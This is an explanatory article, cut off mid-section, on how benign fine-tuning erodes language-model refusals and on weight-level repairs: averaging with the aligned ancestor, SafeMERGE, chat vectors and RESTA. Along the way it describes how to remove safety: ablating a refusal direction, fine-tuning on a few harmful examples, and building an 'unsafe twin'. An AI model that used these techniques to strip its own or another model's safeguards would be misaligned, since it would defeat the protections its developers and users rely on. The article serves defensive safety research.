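# What safety can be restored to a language model from its weights alone

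## How fine-tuning removes safety, and what "without data" means

Companies such as Meta and OpenAI train their chat models to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or fraud. Other people then fine-tune these models, which means training them a little further on their own examples, to make a medical assistant or a school tutor, for instance. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when none of the new examples involve harm. Researchers have proposed many ways to restore the refusals by changing the model's weights directly instead of repeating the safety training. How well such a repair can work depends on what fine-tuning damaged. Some methods also require things besides the damaged model that a person may no longer have, and the methods' names don't reliably show what is required.

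### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Training determines their values, which stay fixed while the model is in use. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. Activations are the intermediate results of the computation, and the model computes them anew for each text.

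The parts of the model pass information along through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds something. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write a layer as two additions. If x is a token's list as it enters the layer, then

h = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens), and x′ = h + MLP(h).

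Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the list into next-token probabilities.

Refusal comes from this same machinery. In safety training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until a refusal becomes the likely reply. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the first method for one of its test models, training it on roughly 10,000 toxic and harmful prompts from a public dataset, paired with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations in a safety-trained model. Subtracting the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones gives a refusal direction. Adding a well-chosen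 refusal direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Refusal therefore depends on weights that the model also uses for everything else, so there is no separate filter that later training could leave alone.

Fine-tuning moves those weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

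−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where u is a user's message, s the standing instructions that precede it, and a the wanted answer. The wanted answers become more likely as the sum falls. No term in it concerns refusals.

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W by adding an update, ΔW. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary freely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers by keeping W fixed and writing the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix. People distribute B and A as a small separate file, called an adapter, and anyone with the original model can add BA to W.

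### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can raise it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, and then tested them with 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. After Alpaca, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. After Dolly, it reached 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on just ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents, raised the rate for GPT-3.5 to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for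 the effect of harmless data but did not test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with refusing.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal portions of Alpaca and Dolly, 14,624 pairs each. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the model on 440 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers increased for every combination of model and dataset. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same questions, but with answers it had generated itself. Harmfulness rose only slightly over the five passes, and it fell after one pass over the Dolly questions. Most of the harm therefore comes from the content or form of the unfamiliar answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself,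 though this conclusion rests on one small model. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when the same team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures that outsiders cannot see.

Guo and colleagues report the largest losses of safety. Fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. A variant first trained on 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the model without the extra safety examples had a rate of 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so a small update delays the loss but does not prevent it. Avoiding examples whose training signal most resembles that of harmful data did not help much, since the 100 least similar examples still produced a rate of 52.7%.

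These figures may partly reflect the training settings. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and a much smaller batch than the official Llama-2 recipe, and Qi and colleagues had already found that both choices make the damage worse. The model also lost about 14 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the training harmed more than its refusals. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the problem to careless settings. A better learning rate and batch size cut the attack success rate of a Llama-2 trained on Dolly from about 16% to under 5%, with similar usefulness. A third instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no loss of safety. Gentle training is clearly worthwhile, but it can't help someone who receives a model that is already damaged.

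### What fine-tuning leaves in place

For repair, the proposed cause of the loss matters more than its size. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly connects the model's existing representation of harmful content to its existing ability to decline, and that fine-tuning disturbs this connection, which they call routing, in the last layers. They measured how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. In the final layer's MLP, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while the corresponding figure for science questions was 1.2. When they read out the residual stream layer by layer, the scores for refusal words still rose towards the last layers, but those for compliant openings rose more.

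They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This result is weaker than it looks because the output step uses only those activations, so copying them would restore almost everything whatever the cause. How easily refusal returns is better evidence. When Guo and colleagues forced the answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the variant with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. A stock phrase adds no knowledge about harm, so that knowledge must have survived in some form.

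Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this idea in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, making 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models. Refusal weakened mainly after training on instruction collections. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 percentage points. Sets of maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, though the maths set raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe on each original model, a weighted sum of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

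At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tunes, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer. There, the fine-tunes with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others. For example, after training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B still refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank, and its score at that later point hardly changed. After training on Alpaca, its score there fell by half, and it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

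A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and on requests from unfamiliar sources the separation at the request itself fell to 84% of its original size. Still, the result is strong evidence against the explanation that the model simply forgot what is harmful. It also fits Fraser and colleagues' experiment, since training a model on answers it wrote itself would hardly change how it begins an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations, including that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, that it occupies a small set of weights, and that the model reverts toward its much larger body of earlier training. Most of these are compatible with a broken connection. If a broken connection is the cause, a repair may need to add very little.

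### Two measures and the judges behind them

For K harmful requests, the attack success rate is (1/K) Σ S(answer i), where S is 1 if a judge calls the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. This rate doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would score perfectly and be useless. The second measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The hard cases are harmless requests that look dangerous, and some test sets contain only these. A repair that lowers one rate by raising the other changes how readily the model refuses but doesn't make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

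The measured success rate therefore depends on the judge S. The simplest judge searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a successful attack if it finds none. Qi and colleagues scored the same outputs of the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 with such a keyword search and with their GPT-4 judge, and got 44.55% from the keyword search and 31.8% from GPT-4. The keyword search made errors in both directions. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that rejects the link, and the search counted it as a successful attack. When asked how to smuggle drugs onto a flight, the model gave instructions that contained the word "illegal", and the search counted them as a refusal.

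Trained classifiers err too, often in the opposite direction. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One human annotator found 48 successes. Keyword search missed 7 of these and added 27 false ones, while a widely used classifier from the HarmBench test suite missed 21 and added 6. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable than the other model under that classifier and safer under OpenAI's moderation tool, but the human labels showed hardly any difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a similar reversal between two Claude models. Comparisons between repairs tested with different judges are therefore unreliable, and a repair that mainly teaches stock refusal phrases will look better under keyword search than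 it is.

Harmfulness scores also vary by chance. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model with the same data and settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending only on the random seed. If a repair improves the score by a few points in a single run, the improvement may be due to chance.

### Three things called "data"

When a method is described as working without data, "data" can mean any of three things. One is the original training data, which includes the text and ratings used to build the safety-trained model and the examples someone later used to fine-tune it. Developers rarely publish the text and ratings, and the fine-tuning examples may be medical records or company files.

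"Data" can also mean safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with the refusals a model should give. New examples can be made even if the original data is lost. But good ones are expensive and often need manual curation, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), and too many of them in the training mix made models reject harmless questions.

The third meaning is calibration prompts, requests that someone runs through the model only to record its activations or to choose the strength of a repair. No one trains the model on answers to them, but they still involve some human judgement because someone had to sort them into harmful and harmless.

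### Five levels of access

A more useful question than whether a repair is "data-free" is what it needs besides the damaged model. There are five possibilities.

1. Nothing. Forcing every answer to start with "I'm sorry", as Guo and colleagues did, requires only the model itself, though as a permanent setting it would presumably spoil harmless answers as well.
2. Another checkpoint, usually the aligned ancestor, the safety-trained model from which the damaged one descends. Safe LoRA, which the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a one-line patch, forces an adapter's weights into a subspace that it derives from an aligned model.
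3. Calibration prompts. To find a refusal direction, someone runs harmful and harmless requests through a model and subtracts the average activations.
4. A repair tool that someone else trained on safety data. *HyperSafe* (2026) trains a network in advance on a collection of fine-tuned models. Given the activations of a new one, it generates a small companion network that brought harmful responses down from 19–31% to below 1%.
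5. New supervision, meaning fresh examples, preferences or rules for training. The amount can be tiny. Ten safety examples undid the damage from 100 harmless ones in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single example returned Llama models to an attack success rate of zero even after malicious fine-tuning.

Each level describes a different requirement, and a method can have more than one. Chhabra and colleagues call their method, SPECTRA, training-free, which it is in that it takes no gradient steps. But it needs the aligned ancestor and sets of harmful and harmless prompts, so it belongs at levels 2 and 3. *HyperSafe* uses no safety data at deployment because its safety training happens beforehand. It also needs calibration prompts, so it belongs at levels 3 and 4. Many other methods described as "training-free" or "data-free" are also at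 level 2, 3 or 4.

In practice, some of these needs are much easier to meet than others. Almost anyone who can run the model can meet the needs of level 3, because lists of harmful requests are public. Level 2 depends on whether the developer released the ancestor, and someone who has downloaded a finished checkpoint, with the adapter already added into the weights, may not know which ancestor to look for.

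## Averaging the fine-tuned model with its aligned ancestor

Fine-tuning adds one update to the aligned ancestor's weights, and that update contains both the new skill and the damage to refusal. The simplest repair takes part of the update back. If θ_ancestor and θ_fine-tuned are the two complete sets of weights, the repaired model is

θ = (1−λ)·θ_ancestor + λ·θ_fine-tuned,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the two weights in the same position. At λ = 0 the result is the ancestor, and at λ = 1 it is the damaged model. The procedure is called linear interpolation. It involves no training, and it produces one ordinary model that costs no more to run than either of the two. It does require a second checkpoint, which puts it at access level 2.

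Since θ_fine-tuned is θ_ancestor + ΔW, the formula can also be written

θ = θ_ancestor + λ·ΔW.

Averaging with the ancestor is therefore the same as shrinking the update. For an adapter, where ΔW = BA, the repaired matrix is W + λBA, so someone who has the adapter as a separate file only needs to multiply either B or A by λ. Multiplying both is an easy mistake that scales the update by λ², which at λ = 0.5 leaves a quarter of the update instead of half.

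### Why a model halfway between two others works

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks need not produce a good one, and usually doesn't. If two networks start from different random weights, their average does no better than guessing, even when both have learned the same task. The two networks may use different internal units for the same function, in which case averaging mixes unrelated units.

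A fine-tuned model and its ancestor are a special case because one began as a copy of the other. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and the units mostly keep their roles. Earlier experiments had found that the error often stays low all along the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied this to a model and its ancestor, and called the method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

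A problem similar to the loss of refusal occurs in image models. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, can classify photographs without further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%. But its average accuracy on five altered versions of the test, which included sketches and unusually difficult photographs, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the two models with λ = 0.5 produced a model that was more accurate than either, with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the altered versions.

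Wortsman and colleagues compared the averaged model with picking one of the two models at random for each image, choosing the fine-tuned one with probability λ. The accuracy of random picking lies on a straight line between the accuracies of the two models. The averaged model did at least as well as random picking for every λ on ImageNet and all five altered versions. They recommended λ = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task, and described the exact shape of the region between the models as an open problem.

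This result may not carry over to refusal. Both image models were trained to give the correct label, and Wortsman and colleagues found that each tended to be more confident on the kind of image it handled better, which let the average combine their strengths. On a harmful request, an aligned ancestor and its damaged descendant tend to give opposite responses, so the average can beat both only if the ancestor is more confident on harmful requests and the descendant is more confident on the new task. The original experiments covered only image classification, but others have since used the method on language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), for instance, averages early and late checkpoints to get varied as well as accurate answers to maths problems.

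Some people who merge models use spherical interpolation, or SLERP, instead of a straight line. SLERP treats each set of weights as an arrow and rotates one towards the other. If Ω is the angle between them, the result is

[sin((1−λ)Ω)·θ_ancestor + sin(λΩ)·θ_fine-tuned] / sin Ω.

SLERP follows an arc between the two weight vectors to preserve their length. A straight line between two vectors of equal length cuts inside that arc, and at its midpoint the length is multiplied by cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between them. The loss is 13% at 60 degrees but about 0.015% at 2 degrees. SLERP and plain averaging therefore give almost the same weights for a lightly fine-tuned model and its ancestor.

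### An invented example

Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request when its score for starting a refusal is higher than its score for starting to comply. The difference between the scores is its refusal margin. The numbers here are made up. The ancestor has a margin of +4 and the fine-tuned model a margin of −2, while the gain on the new task is 0 for the ancestor and 3 for the fine-tuned model. If both quantities change linearly with λ, then

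margin = 4 − 6λ, and task gain = 3λ.

At λ = 0.5 the margin is +1 and the gain is 1.5, so the model refuses again and keeps half of what it learned. The margin reaches zero at λ = 2/3, where the gain is 2, and any λ below that restores this refusal.

But margins differ between requests. On another request, the ancestor's margin might be only +1, and fine-tuning might lower it by the same 6 points, to −5. At λ = 0.5 the margin is −2, and the model still complies. Restoring this refusal requires λ below 1/6, which leaves less than 0.5 of the task gain. Averaging can therefore restore refusals on clear cases but miss borderline ones, so the attack success rate will depend on how many of each the test contains.

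The straight lines are an assumption too. They are exact for the scores if fine-tuning changed only the final matrix. If it changed two successive matrices, then leaving out everything between them, the calculation becomes

(W₂ + λΔW₂)(W₁ + λΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + λ(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁) + λ²ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The last term is the part of the new behaviour that needs both changes at once, and at λ = 0.5 only a quarter of it remains. A skill that depends on many layers changing together could therefore mostly vanish at the midpoint. The damage to safety could also mostly vanish if it depends on many layers in the same way, which would be a reason for optimism.

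Refusal in particular may change abruptly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model's weights where small random changes leave its refusals intact. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples for five passes, and the checkpoint after each pass was placed on the line from the original weights to the final ones. Each pass moved the model further from its original weights until it left the basin. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety can disappear suddenly under fine-tuning, whereas general abilities usually decline gradually.

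Whether a sudden drop helps or hurts depends on where it occurs. If the margin in the invented example stays near +4 until λ = 0.8 and then drops sharply, setting λ to 0.75 would restore almost all of the refusal and keep three quarters of the task gain. If the drop comes at λ = 0.2 instead, the midpoint model complies with the request and keeps only half of the task gain.

Measuring the ancestor's resistance to random changes isn't enough to tell which case applies. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin of Llama-2-7B is wide along the line joining the unaligned and aligned versions but narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. In practice, one can build the model at several values of λ and test each one on harmful requests. This takes little compute, but it also requires calibration prompts.

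### Tests on language models

Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) tested plain averaging as a safety repair in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned models from three families on four tasks, with three random seeds, and averaged each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They measured safety on AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and on HEx-PHI, the 330 prohibited requests that Qi and colleagues assembled. Averaging reduced the loss of safety while preserving or improving performance on the task. The repeated runs matter because harmfulness scores vary so much with the seed alone.

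Farn and colleagues chose λ using validation data from the task. This requires no safety data, but it also means that safety does not affect the choice. The rule works when the task score peaks before λ = 1, as it did for CLIP. If the score keeps rising up to λ = 1, as in the invented example, the rule gives λ = 1 and repairs nothing. They also did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

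In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) retested the idea as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on GSM8K (school maths problems) and PubMedQA (biomedical research questions). They measured safety on HEx-PHI and DirectHarm, a second list of plainly harmful requests, using the classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table gives their results for the maths task, with each cell showing the percentage of maths problems solved, then the percentage of DirectHarm answers judged unsafe.

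| Model | Ancestor | Fine-tuned | Merged with ancestor | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

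For Llama-3.1, merging with the ancestor kept 74% of the gain in maths and removed 87% of the increase in unsafe answers. The two shares would add up to 100% if both measures changed linearly between the two models, so this is a much better trade-off than in the invented example. Qwen-2.5's results were close to linear, with 50% of the gain kept and 56% of the increase removed.

Merging lost the largest share of the fine-tuning gain where that gain was largest. Of the eight combinations of model and task, the two with the largest gains were Qwen-2.5 on maths, with 22 points, and Llama-2 on PubMedQA, with 17. Merging kept about half of the gain in both, compared with 68% to 93% in the other six. Eight cases can't establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, it would be a drawback for anyone who fine-tuned a model because the original did the task badly.

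This may not have been the method of Farn and colleagues. Djuhera and colleagues write the merged model as θ_fine-tuned + α·θ_ancestor and report α = 0.5 as the best setting. Read literally, the formula does not describe an average, because the coefficients add to 1.5. The figures are better evidence about the general trade-off than about the best results that careful averaging can achieve.

Benchmark scores also may not show some of the damage. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, merged sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion weights to adjust them to different human preferences. They found that merging could make the text degenerate in places even when overall performance appeared to improve. They used more elaborate methods than a plain average with an ancestor, but the finding is a good reason to read some of a merged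 model's answers as well as its scores.

### Choosing layer by layer

A single λ shrinks the whole update, including parts that did no harm. SafeMERGE is meant to change only the layers where fine-tuning damaged safety. In selected layers, it blends the fine-tuned adapter with a second adapter trained on safety examples.

To select them, Djuhera and colleagues subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned chat model. For layer i this gives a matrix Vⁱ, which records how alignment training changed that layer. From it they compute

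Cⁱ = VⁱVⁱᵀ / ‖Vⁱ‖, and ρⁱ = cos(ΔWⁱ, CⁱΔWⁱ),

where ‖Vⁱ‖ is the overall size of Vⁱ. Multiplying an update by Cⁱ emphasises the part that lies in the directions that alignment training changed most. The cosine measures how closely the result still resembles the original update. If ρⁱ falls below a threshold τ, the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces its update with

α·ΔWⁱ + (1−α)·ΔWⁱ_safe,

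where ΔWⁱ_safe comes from the safety adapter. The best thresholds were around 0.7. On the maths task α was 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2, so even the selected layers kept most of their original update. SafeMERGE changed 28 adapter layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models.

The test can detect that an update has little to do with alignment, but not whether the update strengthens alignment or undoes it. Reversing an update reverses both of the things being compared, so ρ is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. Djuhera and colleagues, however, say the test catches updates opposed to the safety direction as well as those unrelated to it.

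The cosine test was still far better for choosing layers than a cruder rule based on how far the weights had moved. With the cruder rule, Llama-3.1 solved only 42.1% of the maths problems and gave unsafe answers to 17.4% of the DirectHarm requests, compared with 78.5% and 8.8% under the cosine test.

SafeMERGE did better than merging with the ancestor in every row of the table, but it both selects layers and adds new safety training, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Djuhera and colleagues trained the safety adapter on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 examples from a public dataset of harmful requests with safe answers, and kept the least harmful version. After fine-tuning, 25.3% of Qwen-2's answers were unsafe, and the repair reduced this to 8.2%, well below the ancestor's 18.2%. Restoring what fine-tuning removed would not make a model so much safer than its ancestor, so the safety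 examples probably account for much of the improvement.

SafeMERGE needs two other checkpoints, the aligned ancestor and its unaligned base, as well as new supervision, so it falls under access levels 2 and 5. But the supervision is reusable, since one safety adapter serves every fine-tune of the same ancestor. Djuhera and colleagues also tried more complicated ways of blending the layers, including DARE, which randomly drops part of an update, and found no clear advantage over a weighted average.

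### What comes back with the ancestor

Averaging moves a model towards its ancestor in every respect, so the ancestor must itself be safe. Djuhera and colleagues point out that some "instruct" models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, were trained to follow instructions but not safety-aligned. Aligned models also vary in how safe they are. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 11.3% of the DirectHarm requests, more than twice the rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

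*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages two instruct models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their unaligned ancestors, the base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, got worse as the base model's share grew, then settled near the base model's level. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Averaging with either an aligned or an unaligned ancestor seems to change what a model writes much more than the knowledge it has, so a repaired model probably still has any dangerous knowledge that its ancestor had.

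*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) examines a riskier practice, in which people merge several specialised models to get one with all of their skills. Popular merging methods do not distinguish expertise from misalignment, and the study found that they passed on both. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and task examples and used both to set the merging proportions, which treats safety as one more skill to preserve. This weakens the main attraction of averaging, which is that it needs no safety data.

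Averaging also brings back the ancestor's other faults. If the ancestor refused harmless questions about medicines, the averaged model is likely to refuse more of them than the fine-tuned model did. A jailbreak that worked on the ancestor will probably work on the averaged model too, though neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested this.

Some specialised models have no aligned ancestor because their developers trained them directly from a base model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) handles such models by interpolating between the specialised update and an alignment update from another model.

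## Adding a safety vector taken from other checkpoints

A safety vector is the result of subtracting the weights of a less safe checkpoint from those of a safer one. Adding it to the fine-tuned model is meant to correct only the damage to safety, whereas averaging with the ancestor shrinks the whole fine-tuning update and so removes some of the new skill as well.

The idea comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which defines a task vector as the weights of a model after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before:

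τ = θ_after − θ_before.

Adding a task vector to a model tends to give it the skill for that task, and adding several can give it several skills at once. Subtracting one can remove a behaviour, such as writing toxic text. A safety vector is a task vector for refusal.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combined vectors can interact and produce behaviour that could not be predicted by adding up their separate effects.

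### Alignment from two published checkpoints

The simplest safety vector needs no training, because some developers publish a model both before and after alignment. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat. They wanted a Traditional Chinese chat model without repeating Meta's training on human feedback. They trained the 13-billion-weight base model further on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's two models:

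θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base).

The same sum can be written as θ_chat + (θ_Chinese − θ_base), so adding alignment to the Chinese model gives the same weights as adding Chinese to the chat model. The method therefore suits specialised models that have no aligned ancestor.

GPT-4 scored the new model's answers to 80 translated questions at 7.03 out of 10. The Chinese model scored 6.13 when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 80,000 instructions with answers, and 7.37 when they also added the chat vector. They also had the models continue prompts translated from a collection of toxic web text. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 for the Chinese base model, 0.09 after the instruction fine-tuning and 0.07 with the chat vector. Training Llama-2-chat on the Chinese text gave 0.11, so adding the alignment after the language training worked better than adding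 it before. Chen, Hwang and Lee likewise point out in *InstructionCP* that adapting a model to a new language can weaken its filtering of harmful content.

The method needs two other checkpoints (access level 2) and no safety examples. All the models must descend from the same base and have weight matrices of the same shape. A later method, ElChat, starts from the chat model and doesn't need the base model. According to *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, ElChat gives more robust safety in the new language and better performance in English than a chat vector does.

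A chat vector contains all the changes from alignment training, including those that teach a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. This is useful for a base model, which lacks these skills. A damaged chat model still has most of them, and adding them again could make it worse at the task it has just learned.

### RESTA and the unsafe twin

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, looked for a vector that contains safety and little else. Their method is called RESTA, for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They describe a damaged model as

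θ_damaged = θ_ancestor + δ_task − λ·δ_safe,

where δ_task is the change that the new task needed and λ·δ_safe is an unwanted step away from safety. RESTA adds γ·δ_safe, which cancels the unwanted step exactly if γ equals λ. Nobody can read λ off the weights, so γ is a setting that someone has to choose.

To obtain δ_safe, Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unsafe copy of the ancestor that no longer refuses but has otherwise changed as little as possible. The whole procedure has five steps.

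1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the English Alpaca instructions, which weakened its refusals, and asked it the 550 harmful questions in CatQA, a test set they had written.
2. GPT-4 identified the unsafe answers, and they sampled 100 of those questions, spread across the categories of harm.
3. They fine-tuned the original chat model on the 100 questions with harmful answers, which produced the twin.
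4. They subtracted the twin's weights from the chat model's weights to get δ_safe.
5. They added half of δ_safe (γ = 0.5) to each damaged model.

Making a RESTA vector requires the ancestor model and harmful examples to train on, which puts the method at levels 2 and 5. Once made, the vector only has to be added to a model's weights, and the same vector can be used on many fine-tunes of the same ancestor, although Bhardwaj and colleagues made separate vectors for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished vector is at level 4.

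A variant first applies DARE ("drop and rescale") to the fine-tuning update. DARE sets a random 30% of the update's entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.7, which keeps the update the same size on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues reasoned that fewer entries would oppose the safety vector, but conceded that enlarging the remaining entries might cancel the benefit.

The table shows the percentage of CatQA questions that received an unsafe answer. The rate for the ancestor was 2.2%.

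| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, damaged | RESTA | RESTA with DARE | Full, damaged | RESTA | RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 28.9 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| English instructions | 33.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 34.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Code | 46.4 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Maths | 31.1 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
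| Average | 33.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

RESTA removed about 65% of the average increase in unsafe answers after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning. The code model trained with LoRA still gave an unsafe answer to one question in five. DARE improved the averages by a point or less and made two of the ten models slightly worse, so these results are weak evidence for using it.

Because the twin's training questions came from CatQA, tests with other questions are more informative. On HarmfulQA, which covers different topics, RESTA reduced the average from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. Task scores hardly changed. The largest drop was on code after LoRA, from 15.9% to 14.6%, which is still above the ancestor's 11.6%. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

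RESTA worked less well in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 15.3% of the CatQA questions in Chinese and 10.2% in Vietnamese. For models fine-tuned on Chinese or English instructions, RESTA reduced the Chinese rate from 55.1% to 37.8% after LoRA fine-tuning, and the Vietnamese rate from 45.5% to 24.1% after full fine-tuning. The weaker results may be partly because the harmful examples used to make the vector were in English.

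### What an impure vector does

A small invented example shows why the vector's purity matters. Suppose that two numbers describe a model, the first for the task and the second for safety. The ancestor is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moved the model by (3, −1). Adding the pure safety vector (0, 1) gives

(3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0),

which keeps the whole task change and restores safety. Averaging could bring the second number back to 0 only by returning the model to (0, 0).

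But training on harmful answers changes more than refusal. It might also change the length of the answers, say, or their style. Suppose that it moved the twin by (−0.6, −0.8). The estimated safety vector is then (0.6, 0.8), and restoring safety requires multiplying it by 1.25:

(3, −1) + 1.25·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.75, 0).

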